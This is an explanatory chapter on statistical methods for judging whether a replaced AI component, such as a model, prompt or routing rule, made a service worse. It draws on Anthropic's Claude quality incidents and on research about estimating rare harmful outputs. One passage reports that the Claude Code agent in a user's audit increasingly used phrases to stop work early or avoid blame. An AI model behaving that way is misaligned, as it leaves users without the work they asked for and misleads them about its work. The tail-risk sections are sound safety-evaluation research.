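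By then two more faults were active. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a wrong setting on its Google-made chips that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so a Thai or Chinese word could appear in the middle of an English answer. At about the same time, Anthropic rewrote the code that picks each token and removed an old workaround. The workaround had been hiding an error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Without it, the error sometimes removed the most probable token from the list of candidates. The error appeared only at certain batch sizes and could depend on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

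Anthropic tests changes on benchmarks and releases them to small canary groups first, but these checks did not reveal the faults. The company attributes this to noisy evaluations, Claude's tendency to recover from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules that limited which conversations engineers could read. It also says it did not immediately connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing change. It does not separately explain why canary testing failed to reveal the faults, but a small group contains very few affected requests when a fault reaches only 0.8% of all requests. The misrouting also became serious more than three weeks after it began, by which time a canary test of the original change would probably have ended.

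### Three product changes in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a second wave of complaints to changes in the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code (an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits programs) and two related products, but not the API, which customers' programs use to send requests to the model. By then some users had cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

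| Change | In force | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted once from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster resumption | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had acted |
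| Instruction to keep most answers under 100 words | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Coding quality fell |

Each change reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, erratic decline.

Anthropic's tests of the first change had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort. The company accepted a loss of intelligence that many users would not accept.

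The deletion bug got past code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The instruction about length passed several weeks of testing because the evaluations were too narrow to show the harm.

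### The loss nobody observed

When an operator replaces a component completely, it can compare the old component's loss before the change with the new one's loss afterwards. That difference has two parts:

$$L_{\text{new}}^{\text{after}}-L_{\text{old}}^{\text{before}}=\underbrace{L_{\text{new}}^{\text{after}}-L_{\text{old}}^{\text{after}}}_{\text{implementation effect}}+\underbrace{L_{\text{old}}^{\text{after}}-L_{\text{old}}^{\text{before}}}_{\text{environment drift}}.$$

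The *implementation effect* is the change in outcomes caused by swapping the component while the inputs stay the same. *Environment drift* is the change that would have happened if the old component had stayed in place. Both depend on $L_{\text{old}}^{\text{after}}$, the old component's loss on the new inputs, which the operator has not observed.

Suppose an agent fails on 10% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. An update raises the failure rate on hard tasks to 64% and leaves the rate on easy tasks unchanged. Meanwhile, users become more ambitious, and the share of hard tasks rises from 20% to 50%.

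| Failure rate | Tasks before the update | Tasks after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% (observed) | 35% (missing) |
| New version | 20.8% (missing) | 37% (observed) |

Environment drift accounts for 15 points of the 17-point rise in the observed failure rate, and the implementation effect accounts for the other 2. Restoring the old version would still leave 35% of tasks failing. Drift can also hide the effect of a worse version. If the share of hard tasks had fallen to 12%, the observed failure rate would have dropped to 16.5% even though the new version is worse.

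The update would have added only 0.8 points on the earlier tasks (bottom left cell). The 2 points on current tasks are the relevant figure for deciding which version to run now.

Drift can occur even when the component is as good as possible. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) simulated predictors that knew the true probabilities in each new population. Their measured accuracy still changed between populations, because outcomes are harder to predict in some than in others.

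### Why splitting the change by type of shift is not enough

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a change in performance into the effects of covariate shift (a different mix of inputs) and outcome shift (a different relation between inputs and outcomes). In the paper's example, a model trained on data from West Virginia to predict who has a job was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland.

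A model's loss on some kind of input can be compared between two settings only if that input occurs in both. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared mix of inputs, $S$, that gives most weight to inputs common in both. With $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ as the probabilities of input $x$ before and after, its weights are proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. If $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ are the expected losses on input $x$ before and after, the change in average loss is

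$$\underbrace{\operatorname{E}_S[R_P]-\operatorname{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{outcomes}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{E}_Q[R_Q]-\operatorname{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}.$$

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two input terms is partly arbitrary.

The method assumes that the model stays the same. In the agent example, where the model changed too, the three terms are 5.85, 1.27 and 9.88 points. The middle term reflects the rise from 60% to 64% on hard tasks. The update caused that rise, but the data would look the same if the old version had stayed and the hard tasks had become harder. The split therefore cannot distinguish a new component from a new relation between inputs and outcomes. It also has no earlier loss to compare with for a kind of task that nobody attempted before the update.

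### Running both versions at once

The most direct way to measure the old version's loss on current requests is to keep it running and send it a random share of them. A canary release does this temporarily, exposing both versions to the same drift on average, but operators usually shut down the old version once the release is complete. They could instead leave 1 or 2% of users on it for several more weeks.

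The operator still has to assume that one group's version does not affect the other group's results. If both versions share servers and the new one slows them all down, the comparison will not show the delay. The operator must also randomise whatever changed. A faulty load balancer would affect both models behind it equally, so a test for the 2025 fault would have had to send some requests through the old routing rules.

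Replaying recorded requests through both versions tests them on the same inputs. This allows the paired comparison described for compressed models, which needs less data. But the replay has to reproduce the conditions of live use. The compiler error depended on batch size, so a replay on a quiet test server could easily have missed it.

### Why replay fails for agents

Replay also assumes that the new version would have received the recorded inputs. This is reasonable for single questions, but an agent's actions become part of its later inputs. In traces published by SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, the input grows through a session as file contents and command results accumulate.

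Let $h$ be the history at some step of a session, and $\ell(h)$ the expected loss at that step. A replay measures

$$\operatorname{E}_{h\sim\text{old}}[\ell_{\text{new}}(h)-\ell_{\text{old}}(h)],$$

the average difference over histories that the old version produced. Users experience

$$\operatorname{E}_{h\sim\text{new}}[\ell_{\text{new}}(h)]-\operatorname{E}_{h\sim\text{old}}[\ell_{\text{old}}(h)],$$

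because the new version has to work with the consequences of its own actions.

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and any mistake ruins it. The old version makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the new one on 2%. Replaying single steps would show a 1-point difference, which would pass a 2-point margin. But the old version completes 61% of tasks (0.99⁵⁰) and the new one only 36% (0.98⁵⁰). If the agent usually notices and repairs its mistakes, a replay can instead overstate the difference by making harmless mistakes look serious.

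The deletion bug would have been a hard case for replay. In sessions recorded before 26 March, every history contains sensible actions by an agent that remembered its reasoning. Replaying one request at a time would show how losing that reasoning affects a single step, but not the confused actions that would have followed.

An evaluator can restart whole sessions from the same files and let each version continue on its own, with a program simulating the user. The result then depends on whether the program responds as real users would. Randomly assigning whole live sessions to a version avoids this problem but exposes users to the new version.

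### Checks with known answers

An *old-against-old check*, also called an A/A test, runs the old version against itself through the full experimental setup. The true difference is zero, so a test at the 5% significance level should give a false positive in about 5% of such comparisons. If 14 out of 100 separate comparisons give false positives, the random assignment is faulty or the standard errors are too small. A clean result supports a later comparison only if that comparison uses the same setup and similar traffic.

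The same idea works for servers that are supposed to be interchangeable. If Anthropic had regularly sent the same short requests to its ordinary servers and its servers for million-token inputs, it might have found that the million-token servers gave worse answers. The rounding effects described earlier normally cause small differences, so such a check needs a margin that allows for them.

A *fixed probe set* is a collection of tasks that the operator sends to the live service every day. The inputs never change, so a worse score points to the component, as long as the scoring stays the same too. After the 2025 episode, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A probe set can miss faults that appear only when users do things the probes don't. If every probe starts a new session, the set won't test sessions that have been idle for an hour. A probe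 that sets the reasoning effort itself will miss a change in the default. A tracker can only rule out problems that its tasks would trigger. This limits the objection, made by a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Issue* in April 2026, that a public tracker of Claude Code showed no problem.

### Using unaffected traffic as a control

If the old version is no longer running, traffic that the change did not reach may show how much drift there was. In 2026, API traffic is a possible control for Claude Code. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the change in the control from the change in the product:

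$$(L_{\text{product}}^{\text{after}}-L_{\text{product}}^{\text{before}})-(L_{\text{API}}^{\text{after}}-L_{\text{API}}^{\text{before}}).$$

Suppose the failure rate of the agent in the example rises from 20% to 37%, while the rate on the API rises from 15% to 27%. The estimated implementation effect is 17 − 12 = 5 points. If drift added 15 points in the product but only 12 on the API, the true effect is 17 − 15 = 2 points, so the method overestimates it by 3.

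The method therefore works only if, without the change, both kinds of traffic would have got worse by the same amount. Similar trends in earlier months make this more plausible but cannot prove it. API customers run different tasks from people who use Claude Code. Some dissatisfied users may also move their hardest work to the API, which would change the control just when the operator needs it.

The API could not serve as a control for the 2025 faults because they affected it directly. Google's cloud service would have been a better choice, since misrouting affected less than 0.0004% of requests there and the other two faults did not affect it.

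*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (van Meer and Koning, 2025) adapts this approach to continuous monitoring. Each day, the analyst calculates the gap between the product and its control. If the change had no effect and the daily gaps are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, the first gap after the change is equally likely to take any rank among the earlier ones. With 19 earlier days, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. The analyst converts each new rank into an e-value and multiplies the e-values together, as in the betting game described for Netflix. Gaps that follow a weekly pattern are not exchangeable, but the paper shows that grouping neighbouring days into blocks can reduce the resulting errors.

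### Removing one change at a time

When several changes are active, an operator can remove one and keep the rest. Anthropic tested Claude Code's instructions to the model this way, deleting them line by line and rerunning a broader set of evaluations. The line about length lowered the score on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew it.

Anthropic reports no standard error for the 3% drop and does not say how many evaluations it ran. If it ran many and reported the largest drop, the figure would overstate the harm, although finding the drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. The evidence was good enough to justify removing one line, since doing so had almost no downside, but it does not show that quality fell by 3% in general.

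The effect of removing one change depends on which others are present. If two faults each ruin the same 5% of requests, removing either one alone repairs nothing, so both look harmless, but removing both repairs all 5%. Anthropic encountered interactions between changes in both episodes. The old workaround had hidden the compiler error, and the line about length caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. Three changes give eight combinations, so an operator can test them all if each run takes few resources.

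### Faults that reach few requests

Suppose misrouting lowers accuracy by 20 points on the affected requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, average accuracy falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 3.2 points, which is 20 times as much. The number of requests needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting the smaller fall takes about 20² = 400 times as many requests.

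If 80% of requests normally succeed, detecting the 3.2-point fall with 80% probability in a one-sided test at the 5% level takes about 1,930 independent requests for each version. Detecting the 0.16-point fall takes about 773,000 for each version. A canary group of 10,000 requests would have a standard error of at least 0.4 points, more than twice the 0.16-point fall.

Logs that record which server handled each request make the problem much easier. Detecting a 20-point difference between misrouted and correctly routed requests takes only about 62 of each. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, about 7,750 requests would include 62 misrouted ones. But the operator has to think of comparing servers, and has to correct for the number of other ways it tries splitting the data. Misrouted requests may also differ from the rest, in which case the comparison needs randomisation or a replay.

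### Randomising users instead of requests

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, the same user's follow-ups were likely to go there too. Requests from one session are therefore not independent evidence. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the misrouting had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server, and some had many.

If each session contains $m$ requests and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the variance of the average is

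$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

times what it would be for independent requests. Suppose 16% of sessions, each with 50 requests, stay on faulty servers throughout and lose 20 points from a normal success rate of 80%. Even if all sessions are otherwise alike, $\rho$ is 0.03 and the variance is 2.5 times as large. A test that ignored this would raise false alarms in about 21% of comparisons between identical versions, instead of 5%. In practice, some users also have harder tasks than others, which increases the correlation.

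For an agent, the operator should randomise whole sessions, or users if a bad session affects what people do in the next one. Randomising each request would not solve the problem, because one version would continue from a history that the other had produced. The operator should then calculate the standard error from the variation between the randomised sessions or users, most simply by using one average per user, as suggested for Netflix.

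*Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) extends confidence sequences to data in which results from the same user may depend on one another. It treats each user's results as a block and allows any pattern of dependence within it. The sequence updates only when a block is complete, so a fault early in a long session does not count until the session ends. The general version is an approximation that improves as the number of users grows, and Lindon advises against starting to monitor with very few. It also assumes that users do not affect one another's results.

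Lu and Oh (2026), in *CAQ*, address the same problem for quantiles, such as the delay that only the slowest 5% of requests exceed. Their method is also approximate. It is for services where one customer sends many related requests, a case that the bands in Netflix's canary test did not cover.

### An audit of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed outside evidence about the 2026 episode comes from one heavy user's logs. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 Claude Code session files from 30 January to 1 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo. Claude itself wrote the analysis.

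The audit's main finding is that the agent read much less before it began editing files. The audit estimates the length of the agent's reasoning indirectly, from a signature stored with each reasoning block.

| Period | Files read per edit |
|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 |

The median length of reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After 12 March it was about 600.

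Most of the decline therefore came before 4 March, the date of the earliest change in Anthropic's report. The deletion bug began only six days before the end of the data, and the instruction about length came two weeks after it. The timing of the decline does not align closely with Anthropic's three causes, although InfoQ writes that the symptoms do.

In the Hacker News thread, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team suggested another possible cause. Opus 4.6, launched in February, introduced a feature that lets the model set how long it reasons. The audit's author wrote there that the decline persisted with this feature off and effort at its maximum. If those settings applied throughout, neither the February change nor the lower default effort explains the audit's results.

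The user also increased the workload, running one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. One commenter suggested that the agents had by then written so much code that it had become hard to work with. If so, part of the drift would be a delayed effect of the component's earlier output, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate that effect from a fault in the current version.

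The audit also reports that requests to the model rose 80-fold between February and March. It attributes a factor of 5 to 10 to the larger workload and most of the rest to wasted effort by a worse agent. This separates environment drift from implementation effect, but the drift factor is a rough estimate and the implementation factor is whatever remains. The February request count is also doubtful. The logs contain only 1,498 requests for 5,608 user prompts, and a prompt normally needs at least one request, so they are probably incomplete.

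Another measure counts phrases the agent used to try to stop early or avoid blame. The count rose from 0 before 8 March to 173 in the weeks after. But the user compiled the list of phrases from incidents as they occurred, so it is more likely to match phrases from the later period.

The audit is good evidence that this user's sessions began to change in February, but it does not show how much of the change Anthropic caused. The user could have measured the effect of one setting without Anthropic's help by randomly choosing high or medium effort at the start of each session. But only Anthropic could have run the January version of the whole service on tasks from March.

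## Rare harmful outputs from a language model

Some harmful answers from a language model, such as abuse or information that helps someone injure others, are far rarer than the misrouted requests in the Claude service. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million requests a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each one harmfully. On average, it will give one harmful answer a day. An operator replacing such a model may be able to test tens of thousands of requests, while users may send billions.

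### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the new model answers $n$ randomly chosen requests and none of the answers is harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is $p$, a clean result has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

After 10,000 clean answers, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 0.03%, so a service with ten million requests a day could give up to 3,000 harmful answers daily. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the operator needs 30,000 clean answers, or about 47,000 answers if one is harmful. Even a good model, with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, has a 26% chance of failing the 30,000-answer test by giving at least one harmful answer.

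### Comparing two small rates

The old model presumably gives harmful answers sometimes too, so the operator may only want to show that the new one is not much worse. A ratio is a natural way to express the margin for rates this small. For example, the operator could require the new rate to be less than double the old one.

Suppose both models answer the same number of requests and the operator counts the failures. If the new rate is exactly double, each failure has a 2/3 chance of coming from the new model. If the rates are equal, the chance is 1/2. The comparison is therefore another coin-tossing test, and only the failures carry information. For a 5% error level and an 80% chance of passing when the rates are equal, the total number of failures has to be about

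$$\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13}+0.842\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}}{\tfrac23-\tfrac12}\right)^2\approx 52.$$

If each model fails once in 10,000 requests, collecting 52 failures in total across the two models takes 260,000 requests to each. The table repeats the calculation for other margins and a lower failure rate.

| Increase to rule out | Failures needed, both models | Requests per model at 1 in 10,000 | Requests per model at 1 in a million |
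|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 21 | 105,000 | 10.5 million |
| Twofold | 52 | 260,000 | 26 million |
| One and a half times | 151 | 755,000 | 75.5 million |

These figures are slightly too low, because failures come in whole numbers. With 52 failures, the new model passes if it caused at most 28 of them, which happens 76% of the time when the rates are equal. Raising that chance above 80% takes 58 failures, or 290,000 requests to each model. Sending both models the same requests does little to reduce the number needed unless the models tend to fail on the same ones.

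If the operator already knew the old model's rate exactly, the new model alone would need about 100,000 requests to rule out a doubling. (The discussion of driving software covers evidence inherited from an earlier version.)

### The average of the worst answers

Counting failures treats a rude remark and a dangerous instruction alike. An evaluator can instead score the harm in each answer from 0 to 1 and look at the upper end of the scores. Two measures from finance are common. The *value at risk* at level $\beta$ is the lowest score that at least a share $\beta$ of the answers do not exceed. If $F(x)$ is the probability of a score of at most $x$, this is the quantile $F^{-1}(\beta)$. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average score of the answers beyond that point:

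$$\text{CVaR}_\beta=\frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1F^{-1}(p)\,dp.$$

Suppose 99% of each model's answers score 0.1 or less, and some score exactly 0.1. The remaining 1% all score 0.2 for the old model and 0.9 for the new one. The value at risk at the 99% level is 0.1 for both models, but the CVaR is 0.2 for the old one and 0.9 for the new one.

A band around the whole distribution, like the one from the DKW inequality in the Netflix case, gives an upper bound on CVaR. Only one side of the band is needed. With 95% confidence,

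$$F(x)\ge F_n(x)-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}},$$

where $F_n(x)$ is the observed share of answers that score at most $x$. The true share of answers above any score can thus exceed the observed share by at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case that the band allows, a share $\varepsilon$ of all answers has the maximum score of 1, and the worst observed answers make up the rest of the tail. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $1-\beta$, this gives

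$$\text{CVaR}_\beta\le\frac{1}{1-\beta}\left[\varepsilon+\int_{\beta+\varepsilon}^1F_n^{-1}(p)\,dp\right].$$

With 10,000 answers, $\varepsilon$ is 0.012. For the worst 5% of answers, the bound is at least 0.012/0.05 = 0.24, even if every observed score was zero. For the worst 1%, $\varepsilon$ is larger than 0.01, so the bound is 1, which holds for any model. Lowering the bound for the worst 1% to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million answers that all score zero.

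The data support a tighter bound than this one. If 10,000 answers all score zero, then by the 3/n rule at most 0.03% of answers score above zero, so the worst 1% can average at most 0.0003/0.01 = 0.03. The DKW band is looser because it has the same width everywhere, even though chance errors are much smaller near the ends of a distribution than in the middle.

### Bands that narrow towards the tail

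*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) uses a band that is narrower at the ends. If the scores are continuous, the value of $F$ at the largest of $n$ scores behaves like the largest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. For 10,000 numbers, the largest exceeds 0.9997 with 95% probability, which is the 3/n rule again. Similar limits exist for the second-largest score, the third-largest and so on. The method makes each limit slightly wider so that they all hold at once with 95% probability, and drops the limits for low scores when only the tail matters.

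The guarantee holds for any sample size and any distribution, as long as the test cases are independent draws from the population in use and the largest possible loss is known. The new band can give a much tighter bound than the DKW band. Snell and colleagues chose a threshold for a model that recognises objects in photographs and calculated a bound on its CVaR. The DKW band gave 1.0, the worst possible value, and the new band gave 0.42. The loss on separate test images was 0.21, so even the new bound was twice the measured loss.

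*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applies these bounds to the choice of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before each user's request. Changing this prompt also replaces the component. The paper compares 20 prompts for a chatbot on 3,500 user queries, using a program called Detoxify to score the toxicity of each answer. A prompt was acceptable only if, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of answers would score 0.05 or less. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness exceeded this limit on new queries, but the most helpful of the acceptable prompts stayed within it. The experiment supports choosing a prompt this way, but the limit does not restrict the most toxic 7.5% of answers.

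*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter. The model writes several answers to each request, and a program discards those with a machine-made toxicity score at or above a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the evaluator takes a sample of requests and defines the loss for each as the worst human rating among the remaining answers, so a stricter cut-off can never increase the loss. The evaluator then picks the loosest cut-off for which the upper confidence limit for CVaR is acceptable at that cut-off and at all stricter ones.

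Their confidence limit is the estimate plus a multiple of its standard error. It is less cautious than a band because it concerns a single measure. They claim a guarantee for finite samples in their introduction, but the guarantee they prove is only approximate and improves as the sample grows. In an experiment with 10,000 prompts, the method kept the averages of the worst half, quarter and tenth of answers within the limits. Detoxify replaced the human raters, so the experiment tested the statistics but not how well the method handles people's judgments.

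The approximation matters in small samples. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods with 200 calibration items. The target was to keep the average of the worst fifth of losses at or below 0.4 in 90% of trials. The table shows the results for labelling photographs.

| Method | Trials that kept the limit | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
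| Snell and colleagues | 100% | 0.325 |
| Chen and colleagues | 84% | not reported |
| Shi and colleagues | 96% | 0.082 |

A large distance means that the method was more cautious than necessary. On two other tasks, finding growths in medical images and recognising emotions in text, Chen and colleagues' method also stayed within the limit in only 84% of trials, while Shi and colleagues' method did so in over 92%.

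The newer method sorts the $n$ calibration losses, which divides the range of possible losses into $n+1$ intervals. If $m$ future losses are drawn independently from the same distribution, every possible set of counts across the intervals is equally likely. The method draws many of these sets at random, raises each loss to the top of its interval, and calculates the CVaR for each set. It uses a high percentile of the results as its bound.

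The same fact shows how little a test reveals about the worst future answer. The probability that none of the $m$ future losses exceeds the largest of the $n$ observed ones is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

If an operator tests 10,000 requests and users then send a million, there is a 99% chance that at least one answer will be worse than any in the test. Without further assumptions, the test cannot show how much worse.

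### Forecasting beyond the test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make such an assumption. They rely on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest of many random numbers. Their idea is that a query can be informative even if the model answers it safely, because the same query might get a harmful answer on another attempt. They call the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed query its *elicitation probability*. The forecast then takes five steps:

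1. Draw $m$ test queries and estimate each one's elicitation probability $p$, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular answer from the model.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and find the share of queries $S(\psi)$ that score above each of them.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share, $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, where $a$ is negative.
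5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, $Q(n)=-(\log n+b)/a$, and convert it back to a probability, $\exp(-e^{-Q(n)})$.

Assuming a straight line allows the forecast to go beyond the data. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many independent values tends towards one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of $S$ becomes a straight line far enough into the tail.

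Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in a thousand has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when queries are ten times rarer. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold step, it falls to 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then get a harmful answer with a probability of about $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, compared with 0.01% for the worst query in the test.

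Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

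The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. The largest relative errors were probably for tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was always below 0.02. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

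Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because the model outputs that probability directly, so answers that gave the same information in other words did not count. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked whether each contained a keyword. The average forecast error was only 0.17 powers of ten. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

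They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer, because many small probabilities add up. For up to 500,000 queries, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten.

The extrapolation fails if the ten highest test scores do not lie in the part of the tail where the line is straight. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a trick that almost always works, and all the others follow the line. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including the trick, and the scores of the other queries do not reveal it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. Their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, while a popular service may receive millions of times as many. They expect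 the method to extend that far but did not test it.

A forecast that is usually right within a factor of ten cannot rule out that a replacement's rate of harmful outputs has doubled, but it may still help to decide which of two options is riskier. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast which of two models would write the more effective attack for the same cost. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of a hundred, they were right 79% of the time. This suggests the method could help flag a much worse replacement, though not rule out a slightly worse one.

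### Making rare failures more common in the test

Other researchers change how they sample so that failures turn up more often. Angell and colleagues first showed how many failures a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models, used an automatic judge to score the answers, and counted how many requests received at least one harmful answer.

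| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can change which model looks safer. At first, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 answers per request, it had done so for more of them.

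Angell and colleagues use importance weighting to avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time. This method, which corrected old test results for a new mix of images, here corrects for drawing answers from a different model. They alter the target model's internal signals to make an unsafe version, draw answers from that version, and weight each answer by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1/2 under the unsafe version and 1/10,000 under the target model. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0002. If 250 of 500 samples are harmful, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the target model is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001.

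With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and its estimates generally agreed with those from 10 to 20 times as many ordinary samples. It requires access to the model's internals. It also works badly if the real model can be harmful in a way that the unsafe version rarely is, because the sample will usually miss that behavior. Comparing two replacements requires an unsafe version of each, and the comparison may be unfair if one unsafe version imitates its model better than the other.

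Angell and colleagues also found that an innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so an estimate for one wording is poor evidence about the topic as a whole.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare output using only the model's answers. It divides the rare event into stages and multiplies their probabilities. If a tenth of random prompts lead to an answer above some length, a tenth of those lead to a much longer one, and so on for four stages, the final event has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. At each stage, the program makes small changes to the prompts whose answers came closest to the rare event, and keeps a change only if the new answer still passes the current threshold. Some estimates took as few as 200 answers.

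They measured excessively long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power, and did not measure harm to people. They generated the prompts with a mathematical procedure rather than taking them from users, so they present the results as a standard for comparing models, not as rates to expect in use. The comparison also depends on the procedure, since the estimates varied substantially when they changed it.

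### When harmful requests become more common

All the bounds above assume that the test requests resemble those in use. If the requests that lead to harm could be up to ten times as common in use as in the test, the density-ratio bound for image classifiers multiplies the limit by ten. The limit after 10,000 clean answers then rises from 0.03% to 0.3%, and bringing it back to 0.03% takes 100,000 clean answers.

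A comparison between two models can also fail, as it did in the sorting office. If the old model gives harmful answers only to questions about medicines and the new one only to questions about weapons, they may give harmful answers at the same rate in the test, but their rates will differ when questions about weapons become more common.

Zollo and colleagues extended their bounds to known shifts. Their method starts with 40,000 scored ordinary queries and keeps each one with a probability proportional to its estimated density ratio, so that the remaining queries resemble the new ones. It then widens the bound to allow for errors in the estimated ratios. They applied it to 38,961 queries that people had written to provoke harmful answers. For the median answer, the bound from ordinary queries was a toxicity of 0.00078, below the actual value of 0.00083. The corrected bound, 0.0154, held but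 was nearly 19 times the actual value. The method would have far less data for the tail, because only a few of the queries it keeps produce very toxic answers.

### Graders that err more often than the model

Nobody can read 260,000 answers from each of two models, so evaluators usually let a program decide which ones are harmful. If the program makes mistakes more often than the model gives harmful answers, the results mainly reflect the program's mistakes. Suppose it detects 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. For a model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the share of flagged answers is

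$$0.9\times0.0001+0.001\times0.9999=0.00109,$$

or about 11 in 10,000. Fewer than one flag in ten is correct. If a replacement doubles the true rate, the share of flagged answers rises by only 8%. Even if the true rate rises tenfold, the flagged share rises by just 74%. A test for whether the flagged rate has doubled could therefore approve a model that is ten times as harmful.

False alarms also accumulate when evaluators sample many answers to each request, as Angell and colleagues did. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. The much lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge in their study erred less often than that, at least on those models' answers. But a judge may make more mistakes on one model's writing style than on another's, which would distort a comparison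 between them.

People can remove the false alarms by checking every flagged answer. With 260,000 answers from each model, they would have a manageable 280 or so flagged answers per model to check, of which about 23 would be actually harmful. Because the program misses a tenth of the harmful answers, the operator would need about 290,000 answers from each model to find 52 failures in total, before the adjustment for whole numbers.

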